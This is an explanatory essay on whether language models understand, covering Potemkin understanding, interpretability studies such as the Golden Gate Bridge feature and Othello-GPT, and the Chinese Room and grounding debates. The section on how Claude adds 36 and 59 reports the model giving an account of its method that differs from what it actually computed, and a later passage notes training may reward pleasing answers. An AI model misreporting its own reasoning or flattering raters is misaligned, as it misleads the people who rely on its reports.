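That objection works against defining understanding as a click of insight, but it mostly doesn't apply to Bourget's view, because seeing the peppercorn beside the ball is an experience of the sizes themselves, not a feeling of having understood them. A better objection starts from what the experience lets people do, such as quickly judge how small the Earth would look from near the Sun or how little of the Sun it would hide. If a machine could make all these judgments from the figures alone, it would have everything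 that seemed to make the experience useful. One could still insist that the machine lacked understanding, but it would be hard to say what it didn't understand.

The case that understanding requires experience is stronger when the subject is a person. A psychologist might chart all of Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, hopes and fears, and how each depended on the others. Many thinkers, in a tradition that goes back to Giambattista Vico in the eighteenth century, have held that the psychologist would still not know how the world looked to Lincoln. Critics reply that people easily project their own concerns onto others, and often live through events without being able to explain them. Both sides may be right, since knowing what grief is like is different from being able to explain why someone is grieving. A good friend probably needs both kinds of understanding, while a machine that explains the tides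 needs only the explanatory kind.

### Potemkin understanding

If a student can define a haiku, teachers usually assume the student can also recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same assumption is safe for language models. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then filled in a line of a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

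"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" bases its argument on the predictable ways people misunderstand concepts. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions are enough to expose it. The paper represents an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible definition or example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and the correct interpretation as f*. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that nobody with a mistaken human interpretation could answer entirely correctly. A model has Potemkin understanding if its f agrees with f* on the keystone but differs from it elsewhere. An exam made for people is a poor test of such a model, because the model can make mistakes that no human makes.

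The experiment covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models first defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly by judging whether something was an example, producing examples that met certain conditions, and editing examples, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part. The table shows how often they failed at these tasks.

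| Model | Judging examples | Producing examples | Editing examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate for judging examples, so that 1 means no better than guessing. A blogger complains in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* that this makes the numbers look worse than they are, and halves the rates for judging, producing and editing examples. However, according to the original description, they doubled only the rate for judging, so the blogger's rates of 20% for producing and editing are too low.

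The blogger's more important objection is that people can also recite definitions they can't apply, like students who memorise them for exams or the child in the fire example. A definition is therefore not a keystone even for humans, which is why good teachers also set exercises. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to a human comparison group. They offer examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but these don't show how often people who can recite the definition would fail. They partly anticipated the objection by simulating stricter tests, in which a model also had to judge several examples correctly to pass. This improved its results on further examples only modestly.

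The blogger guesses that people would still fail less often than the models did, which is plausible. But some failures may have more to do with an ability other than understanding. Tokens don't directly show how words sound, so a language model might understand what a rhyme is but be bad at recognizing one. This doesn't explain the failures in game theory.

Two further tests measured whether models are consistent. In the first, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged its own work in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In the second, models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and then graded the answers, some of which they had been told to make slightly wrong. The grade differed from the expected one in 31% of cases overall and in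 33% for o3-mini, so reasoning models had no clear advantage. In one case, a model correctly wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then judged this incorrect. Mancoridis and colleagues count any such disagreement as a failure to understand, though some may be slips, or may occur because an answer that was meant to be wrong was too close to right.

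These models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with the much stronger models of 2026. The low rates of self-contradiction in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 suggest that this problem was already shrinking. The gap between defining a concept and applying it may have shrunk too, but DeepSeek-R1's failures in editing are a reason not to assume so.

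### What behaviour can show

A language model could satisfy Woodward's and de Regt's accounts by its behaviour alone. If it reliably answers unusual "what if" questions about fires, or applies circuit theory skilfully to houses no textbook describes, it has the ability they require. Hills's list of abilities is just as easy to test, but she also requires belief, which is harder to test unless believing something is also a matter of how one behaves.

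On Kvanvig's and Grimm's accounts, good answers are only evidence of an underlying grasp. Wilkenfeld's account requires evidence from both a system's answers and its internal workings, because the answers show that the system can recover the facts, but only an examination of its internal workings can show how compactly it stores them. If understanding also requires experience, neither kind of evidence is enough without an accepted measure of experience.

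*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) proposes three levels of understanding that could be identified inside a model. In the case of the fire, they might look like this. A model has the concept of a loose joint if the same internal state responds to it however the text describes it. It understands the state of the world if it connects that concept with this particular house. It has principled understanding if it has replaced many memorised cases with a compact mechanism that relates current and resistance to heat.

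Something like the last step happens in small networks. After a long period of seeming only to memorise its training examples, a network can suddenly begin to solve new ones, and its internal complexity usually falls at the same time. Researchers call this *grokking*, and it is close to what we would look for on Wilkenfeld's account. But Beckmann and Queloz also stress that large models keep their shallow shortcuts alongside the better mechanisms. The same model may answer one question about the fire from a principle and the next from a familiar phrase, and both answers may be correct.

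## Do language models build inner models of what they describe?

Dr Decode could rank EQUATION above LOOK-UP by reading the code of both programs. Nobody can read a language model this way, because no programmer wrote the billions of weights that determine its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour. Chen and colleagues link this work to model-based accounts, on which understanding depends on a system's internal properties. The work also bears on the retrieval question, because a model can give the same correct answer whether it stored or calculated it.

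Their findings bear on all three levels of understanding that Beckmann and Queloz propose: concepts, the state of the world and principles.

### Directions, probes and interventions

When a network processes a token, each unit in a layer takes on a number called its activation. Researchers treat the layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Their main working hypothesis is that the network encodes a *feature*, such as furriness or being plural, as a direction in this space. The further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

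Researchers often look for a feature with a probe, a small separate program that they train to tell activations with the feature from activations without it. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results, plus a constant. Suppose a layer has two units with activations x₁ and x₂, and a probe for plural subjects has learned the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 1. If the activations are 3 and 1, the score is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, which is positive, so the probe classifies the subject as plural. If they are 1 and 2, the score is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which is negative, so the probe classifies it as singular.

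A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Tree rings, for example, carry information about past rainfall that the tree doesn't use. To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to intervene by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. When Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model became worse at choosing the verb, so it must have been using that information.

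Researchers can't just label the units one by one, because each unit takes part in many features. A layer with 1,000 units has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model needs far more features than that. It seems to fit them in by using directions that are only *nearly* at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

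Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, separated the overlapping features of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released that year. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction and each f is how active that feature is. Training penalises both inaccuracy and high feature activity, so most of the f's are zero for any given token. The longest list of directions had about 34 million entries, and on average fewer than 300 were active at a time.

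One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the bridge for about 1,000 of the feature's activations. The strongest activations were almost all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist attractions. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. According to Anthropic, it responds to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek too.

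*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The name can still be right for strong activations if weak ones far outnumber them. But then we know what the feature means only when it is strongly active, and the network may be using the weak activations for something else.

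The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, and the model brought every conversation round to the bridge. When asked about its physical form, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of replying that it had none. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the feature as one of millions that the company can turn up or down.

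The autoencoder gives only an approximate picture of the model. It accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, and about 65% of its 34 million directions never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. More worryingly, Heap and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable features even from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A feature with a sensible label is therefore weak evidence by itself, and most of the evidence has to come from the interventions.

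### Is a useful correlate a representation?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the model represents the bridge. Any system that predicts text well has to develop internal states that correlate with what the text is about, so we should expect some state in Claude to correlate with such a famous bridge. That state can do so without being *about* the bridge.

Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that most philosophical theories of representation share. An internal state has to carry information about what it represents, and the system has to use that information to guide what it does. Williams (2026) and Yetman (2025), whose views Beckmann and Queloz adopt, add that this use should explain the system's success. A fuel gauge meets both conditions when a driver relies on it to avoid running out of petrol. Tree rings meet only the first, because they carry information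 about the tree's age that the tree doesn't use.

Beckmann and Queloz think the steering experiment shows that Claude's feature is more than a correlate, because changing the feature changes the model's output. They are right, but the experiment doesn't quite show that the feature explains any of the model's successes. Turning the feature up to ten times its maximum made the model produce a false statement, and such an extreme signal may affect the network in ways that don't occur in normal operation. The evidence would be more convincing if removing the feature made the model worse only at questions about the bridge. The grammar experiment is closer to this, since the model lost an ability when it lost the information.

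A representation also has to be capable of being wrong. Philosophers often discuss a frog with a nerve cell that responds to flies and occasionally to bees. The response to a bee could be a mistake, or the cell could represent "fly or bee". The usual argument for calling it a mistake is that evolution selected the cell for catching flies, so that is its function. Training also selects a language model's internal states for what they contribute to its performance, which may give them functions in the same sense.

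Millière and Buckner show how one could look for mistakes in a model's internal states. Suppose a model writes "The key to the cabinets are". We can probe its activations to see whether they wrongly encode the subject as plural. If they do, we can change that encoding to singular without changing anything else. If the model then writes "is", we have good reason to think that an internal state was wrong about the subject and caused the error. A state that can be right or wrong about something, and that the model's success depends on, seems to be more than a useful correlate.

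The sceptic is therefore right that probes show only correlation, as do many features that researchers have labelled but never tested. Someone who wouldn't accept any such test as evidence must mean more by "representation", perhaps conscious thought or a connection to the actual bridge. That is a legitimate demand, but it is a different objection from the one about correlation.

### A board game and a street map

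The simplest knowledge of the state of the world is a stored link between features, such as one from the Golden Gate Bridge to San Francisco. A board game is harder because the facts change with every move. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

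Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves reliably, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had held back from training, which accounted for a quarter of all possible games. Beckmann and Queloz report that when the group examined the model's internal states, linear probes for "black" and "white" failed, but more complex probes could read off the state of a square with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

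This result was open to doubt because a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the board from any record of the moves. The probe might have computed the position itself instead of finding it in the network. Neel Nanda and his co-workers removed most of this doubt by probing for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". With these labels, linear probes, which can compute little on their own, recover the whole board almost perfectly. The labels make sense for a network that predicts both players' moves, since a disc that blocks one player helps the other.

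Both groups also found that changing the internal state for one square made Othello-GPT predict moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Beckmann and Queloz use this to answer sceptics who compare the model to a climate simulation. Othello-GPT has something inside it that stands for each square, and changing it changes the predictions accordingly. A scientist can detect jet streams in a climate simulation even if no variable in the program stands for one, and we wouldn't credit the simulation with understanding them.

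They also found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, so a plot of them looks like the board. This is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues had seen a fainter version of the same pattern with probes trained on random data derived from the moves, and nobody has shown that the network uses the layout.

Othello-GPT has a *world model* in the minimal sense that Millière and Buckner define, an internal representation that preserves the structure of the system's surroundings and affects its behaviour. Later work found that it tracks the board with many local rules, some of which conflict, so it doesn't seem to use a single procedure. One rule, for example, updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and the neighbouring squares are in a particular state. Near the end of a game, the network seems to rely less on its representation of the board and more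 on shortcuts. There is also no evidence that it uses this representation to simulate future moves, as a person does when planning.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on directions for taxi rides in New York. It was good at choosing the next turn, but the street map they reconstructed from its choices was impossible.

A network could give good directions from an impossible map. Suppose two routes lead to the same corner, one from the north and one from the west. On a real map, a driver at that corner can reach the same places whichever way they came. A network that has only learned what usually follows each route might treat the corner as two different places. Each next turn could still be legal, because it was common in the training data. The inconsistency would matter once a closed street forced the driver off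 the usual routes.

The two studies are compatible. Othello-GPT shows that training on sequences alone can produce an internal model that the network uses, and the taxi study shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee a coherent one. Millière and Buckner leave open whether a world model has to be coherent as a whole. People's mental maps of cities also contain errors, but most people know that a corner is the same place whichever way they approach it.

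### From an addition table to an algorithm

The best evidence that a network can acquire a principle comes from arithmetic on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this kind of addition on a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. They trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums, or 30%. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so its input didn't show that 5 comes after 4.

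It soon answered every training sum correctly but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of those right too. Nanda and colleagues then worked out how it did this.

The network turns each number into an angle on a circle where 113 steps make a full turn. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, or 13 after going once round the clock. The angle for 55 is about 175 degrees and the angle for 71 is about 226, which together make 401 degrees. The circle automatically starts again after a full turn, so this is the same position as 41 degrees, the angle for 13.

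The calculation has three steps:

1. For numbers a and b, the network produces cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The frequency w is 2πk/113, where k is the number of full turns the circle makes as the numbers run from 0 to 113.
2. It combines them using formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb).
3. It gives every candidate answer c, from 0 to 112, the score cos(w(a + b − c)).

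A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the score is 1. On a slow circle, though, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as well. On a faster circle, immediate neighbours score lower, but some candidates further away come close to the maximum. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the effect for 55 + 71, using the simplification that all five circles count equally.

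| Candidate | One slow circle (k = 1, not used) | One fast circle (k = 14) | All five circles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.712 | −2.0 |
| 21 | 0.903 | 0.998 | 1.4 |

Only the right answer scores highly on every circle. To check that the network works this way, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its output. The network performed clearly worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies, but slightly better when they removed everything except those five.

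They also tracked how the network changed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually built the trigonometric method, but its results on unseen sums hardly improved. Those results jumped only in the next stage, when it lost the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorised answers, which had acted as noise that drowned out the general method. The change depended on a penalty on large weights, which favoured the general method because storing thousands of separate answers takes more weight than one method that covers them all. Without this or a similar penalty, the networks went on memorising.

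This matters to the retrieval question because a single network, trained on the same objective throughout, went from something like LOOK-UP to something like EQUATION. It got every training sum right at both stages, so testing it on those sums couldn't have revealed the difference. For thousands of passes, the network also contained much of a general method that wasn't visible in its results on new sums.

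Beckmann and Queloz think the finished circuit meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding, including compressing many facts into one principle. That seems too generous, because the network fails Woodward's "what if" test. It can't work out 55 + 71 on a clock with 114 positions, which a child who understands clocks could easily do. The network has a general method for one clock, which is much more than a lookup table but less than an understanding of addition.

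Networks can learn more than one method for modular addition. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers who changed the training settings found networks that solved the problem with a different circuit, which they called the Pizza. Two networks with equal scores may therefore have learned different things.

Some networks predict well without learning the underlying principle. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits accurately but had not learned Newton's law of gravitation. An orbit is a regular curve, and one can continue a curve without knowing what force produces it. Kepler described how planets move without knowing Newton's law. Accurate prediction can therefore be strong evidence that a system has learned a pattern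 but little evidence that it has found the cause.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The clock network was trained on a single task. A large language model learns addition from a mass of text about everything, so we can't expect its method to be as neat. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, calculates 36 + 59. According to Beckmann and Queloz's summary, several mechanisms work at the same time to produce the answer, 95. One estimates that the answer is around 92, another uses the final digits to determine that it ends in 5, and a third favours answers that end in 95.

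Nikankin and colleagues (2025) call such a collection a "bag of heuristics" in the subtitle of *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. The phrase makes the method sound worse than it is, because the rule for the last digit works for every pair of whole numbers, and people who add on paper also rely on a memorised table of single-digit sums. But unlike carrying digits, which always gives the right answer when done without slips, combining an estimate with a last digit works only if the estimate is close enough. Here the estimate of 92 leads to 95, the nearest number that ends in 5, but an estimate of 89 would have led to 85.

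When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. That method works for 36 + 59, but Claude hadn't used it. Claude presumably learned to explain addition from texts that explain it, and learned to add separately. By Hills's standard, giving a correct explanation is part of understanding. But this explanation is evidence of what Claude knows about arithmetic, not of how it reached the answer. People often can't explain their own thinking either. Few of us could say how we know that 7 × 8 is 56 or how we recognise a friend's face.

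### Good mechanisms beside bad ones

Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, including word-for-word memory, crude shortcuts and general procedures. Training puts little pressure on a large model to get rid of the poorer mechanisms, so the model keeps them and runs many mechanisms at once. For example, when Claude 3.5 is given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and raises the probability of every sport, including football. Another responds to the name and raises the probability of basketball in particular.

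Merullo and colleagues (2025) found a way to separate some of these mechanisms. They measured how much the model's performance depends on each part of its weights across many inputs. Weights that support a general procedure matter for many more inputs than weights that store one passage. When they removed the weights that rarely mattered, the model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but it mostly kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. This supports the earlier suggestion that a model may recall the height of a mountain and calculate the slope of a line, and shows that the two abilities depend on partly different weights.

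However, a good mechanism doesn't always determine a model's output. Kim and colleagues (2025) found a circuit that handles syllogisms, simple arguments with two premises, by their logical form. Other parts of the same model respond to whether the statements are plausible, and these can override the circuit. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than one about apples being fruit.

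People also reason by shortcuts and let plausibility sway them. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from models because they can notice this and override it, and because they look for a few principles to explain many facts. This describes people at their best, and a reasoning model that checks its written steps may do something similar. But someone who has found a circuit that follows the rules of logic doesn't know how the model will answer the next question, because the circuit competes with everything else the model has learned.

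## Can a system trained on text know what its words mean?

A network could contain a circuit that follows the logic of an argument about apples but nothing that connects the word "apple" to the fruit. Philosophers call this kind of connection *intentionality*, or being about something. The best-known argument that no program can produce it is much older than language models.

### The Chinese Room

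In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. A program with stored information about restaurants can work out that he didn't eat the hamburger. Some researchers claimed that a computer running the right program literally understands the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called this view *strong AI* and tested it by imagining himself in the computer's place.

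John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes, but he has rules in English for which symbols to hand out in response to the ones that come in. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and the symbols he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and none of the Chinese ones.

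The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the argument in this form:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run this program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general version of the argument. He argued that programs are purely formal, meaning they respond only to the shapes of symbols (syntax), while minds have contents (semantics). The Chinese room is meant to show that syntax alone is not enough for semantics. Searle concluded that a program alone is not enough for a mind.

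Block's objection to the look-up machine concerned one kind of program, while Searle's applies to all programs. Searle still accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines, and he allows that other materials might have the same causal powers as brains.

### The system, the robot and the brain

The *systems reply* agrees that the man understands no Chinese, but denies premise 2 because he is only part of the system that runs the program, like the processor in a computer. The system also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answers that he could memorise all of this and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese words mean.

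This answer assumes that a person understands whatever any part of them understands. The philosopher Jack Copeland objects that parts of our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole argues that if someone asked the room, in Chinese, what it had for breakfast, the reply wouldn't describe Searle's breakfast, so if anyone understands the question, it is someone with different memories and opinions. Searle replies that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are good, and that whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He is right about that, but he still hasn't proved that nothing in the system understands.

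Proponents of the *robot reply* accept both premises for a computer that only exchanges symbols, but deny that the conclusion extends to a computer that can see and move. Searle points out that this gives up strong AI, since the program is no longer enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from a camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and learns no Chinese. Jerry Fodor objected that a man passing notes may be the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, so his failure doesn't show that every link would fail. Fodor's objection seems right, because the robot reply is about what the symbols are connected to, not what the man knows about them.

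The *brain-simulator reply* concerns a program that copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Its defenders accept premise 2 for Schank's programs but deny it for this one, because they think the formal structure of a brain is enough for meaning. Searle responds by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in water pipes arranged like the speaker's neurons. He thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese.

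In the original room, Searle could report that he understood nothing, but here he relies on the intuition that plumbing can't understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that supports the opposite intuition. Surgeons replace the failing neurons of a patient, Otto, one at a time, with artificial ones that respond exactly as the originals did. Otto goes on talking as before, and if he ends up understanding nothing, it is hard to say when he stopped.

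### Do learned networks escape the room?

Schank's group wrote its rules by hand, while a language model's weights come from training. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* claims that this difference defeats Searle's argument, because a trained model places words on a map of meaning, and Searle's room had no such map. In a simple version with two dimensions, deadliness and speed, a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is then √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2 from the scorpion and √(2² + 7²) ≈ 7.3 from the tiger. A language model's map has thousands of dimensions.

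Searle's argument survives this in its original form. Running a trained network is arithmetic that a person could do by hand. Producing a single token from LLaMa-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, would take nearly 13,000 years at one multiplication per second, but the argument only requires that it be possible in principle. Searle would know no more Chinese after doing the multiplications than before. He also allowed for "any formal program you like", so it makes no difference who or what produced the rules.

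The map also connects words only to other words. Nonzero replies that many models now accept images, and can name an apple that someone holds up to a phone's camera. Searle would treat the images as more symbols, like the input from the robot's camera. In both cases, his argument shows only that the man would learn nothing from the symbols.

Learned networks weaken Searle's answer to the systems reply. He said that the part of him that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". This describes Othello-GPT poorly, because its internal states stand for the squares of the board. Defenders of the systems reply can now point to such states as well as to good answers. Paul and Patricia Churchland took a similar position in 1990. They agreed with Searle about programs that follow rules for symbols, but thought that brains work by transforming vectors and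 that a computer that did the same might understand.

### The dictionary and the octopus

Stevan Harnad's *symbol grounding problem* (1990) is about meaning rather than understanding. Suppose you know no Chinese and try to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of shapes you look up leads only to more shapes, never to the things they stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Harnad wanted to know how a system's symbols could have *intrinsic* meaning, which doesn't depend on a person interpreting them. Harnad applied the problem only to systems built from symbols and rules, and thought that adding neural networks could help solve it.

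Language models are neural networks, but a similar problem arises for them. The vectors they use to represent words aren't arbitrary the way a word's shape is, because words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. But if all the contexts consist of text, the model still seems to relate words only to other words, as a dictionary does.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is excellent at finding patterns taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns to predict how one of the islanders will reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It manages small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks,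 and the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

The story suggests that the octopus would eventually give itself away, and that it never knew what the words meant, even while the small talk went well. Language models have shown that the first claim is a poor guide to what a system can do with text alone. The octopus had overheard only two people, while models learn from an enormous share of what people have written, including advice about bears. But the second claim, about meaning, doesn't depend on whether the octopus gets caught.

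That claim rests on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across. As *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) summarises the argument, a model can't learn speakers' intents because it can't perceive the things they intend to talk about. The argument therefore assumes that words get their meaning from what speakers intend to say about the world, and that nobody can work out those intentions from text alone. Each of the main replies starts from a different theory of meaning.

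### Meaning from relations between concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) object that the octopus argument assumes that reference, the link between a word and a thing, determines meaning. "Perpetual motion machine" has a clear meaning although no such machine exists. Two phrases can also share a referent but differ in meaning, as "the author of *Hamlet*" and "the author of *Macbeth*" do. Piantadosi and Hill think meaning comes from *conceptual role*, the way a concept relates to other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" gets its meaning from its relations to "machine", "energy" and "impossible". People use their concepts when they write, so text contains a lot of evidence about these relations. We have to examine a model's internal states to find out whether it has learned them, because we can't tell from facts about its training.

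Relations between concepts don't seem enough on their own to connect a concept to one thing rather than another. Suppose you have a table of the distances between all the towns in a country, but no names. You could draw a map from it, but you couldn't tell whether the map was mirrored. If the table was detailed enough, it might fit only one country on Earth, but you would have to look at the Earth to find out which.

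Millière and Buckner describe further problems. If every relation contributes to meaning, then learning that whales are mammals changes what someone means by "whale", "mammal" and "fish", and two people hardly ever mean the same thing by a word. Ned Block, who also developed a theory of conceptual role, included a concept's links to perception and action, which a model that only reads and writes text doesn't have in any straightforward sense.

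### Inherited names

Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His ideas of the two trees were the same, yet his word "elm" referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, because other people in his community knew the difference. Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Someone names a child Giuseppe Peano, and other people pick up the name and pass it on. A student who believes only that Peano discovered certain axioms of arithmetic still refers to Peano, even though another mathematician found them first.

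Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to language models. If ants happened to trace the word "Peano" in the sand, it wouldn't refer to anyone. But a model gets the word from texts whose history leads back to Peano, and this history may be enough for the model's word to refer to him. If so, the octopus doesn't need to see a bear to refer to bears, just as we didn't need to meet Peano to refer to him.

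The main objection is that passing on a name takes an intention. If you name your cat Peano after the mathematician, you aren't talking about him when you say that Peano wants to be fed. Kripke therefore required a speaker who learns a name to intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from did. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses this requirement to argue against Mandelkern and Linzen.

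Millière and Buckner discuss two ways around the intention requirement. Koch (2025) thinks a model's design can replace the intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use, which keeps new uses of a name consistent with old ones. Pepp (2025) drops the requirement and argues that mechanical repetition can pass on a name. Koch's proposal fits the cat example fairly well. If you tell a model about your cat Peano, it will use the name for the cat in that conversation and for the mathematician in others. Critics can accept that the model distinguishes the two uses and still deny that it intends anything.

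### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière give training a larger role. They hold that an internal state is about whatever selection shaped it to track, as with the frog's nerve cell. Training on next-token prediction selects states that help a model match text, whether or not the text is true. If a mistake is common enough in the training data, the model does better by predicting it. But when people rate the model's answers, they can reward it for being right about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this can give some of its internal states the function of tracking the world, and so make them about it. They don't claim the model would therefore understand anything.

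Their view implies that a model trained only on text can have states that refer to things, and that training on images as well doesn't guarantee such states. Learning which captions go with which pictures is also pattern matching, and a camera alone doesn't provide a standard of correctness.

Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that training on human ratings matters so much. He thinks it mainly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representations largely unchanged, and he notes that earlier GPT models handled meaning in a similar way without it. But a state can acquire a function without changing much, as a stone becomes a doorstop when someone keeps it by the door for that purpose. A more serious difficulty is that raters also reward answers that merely please them, so the same training may select some states for producing pleasing answers.

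### Libraries and librarians

A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if it was made by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call this *derivative* meaning, because it depends on what the biographer wrote. They call the view that language models' words get their meaning this way "bibliotechnism". It is a version of the cultural-technology view, according to which a model resembles a library rather than a librarian.

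The obvious problem is that models write new sentences, which they can't have copied. Lederman and Mahowald answer with some simple programs. One picks words at random from human texts. Each word means something, because the program copied it from someone who meant it, but if the words happen to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence is a fluke and means nothing as a whole. Another program takes a real sentence and swaps in a different name, which might give "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false, so it must mean something, although perhaps nobody had ever written it. Unlike the first program, the name-swapping program reliably preserves the grammar of the original. If a program reliably preserves the right features of human text, even its new sentences can inherit meaning from that text.

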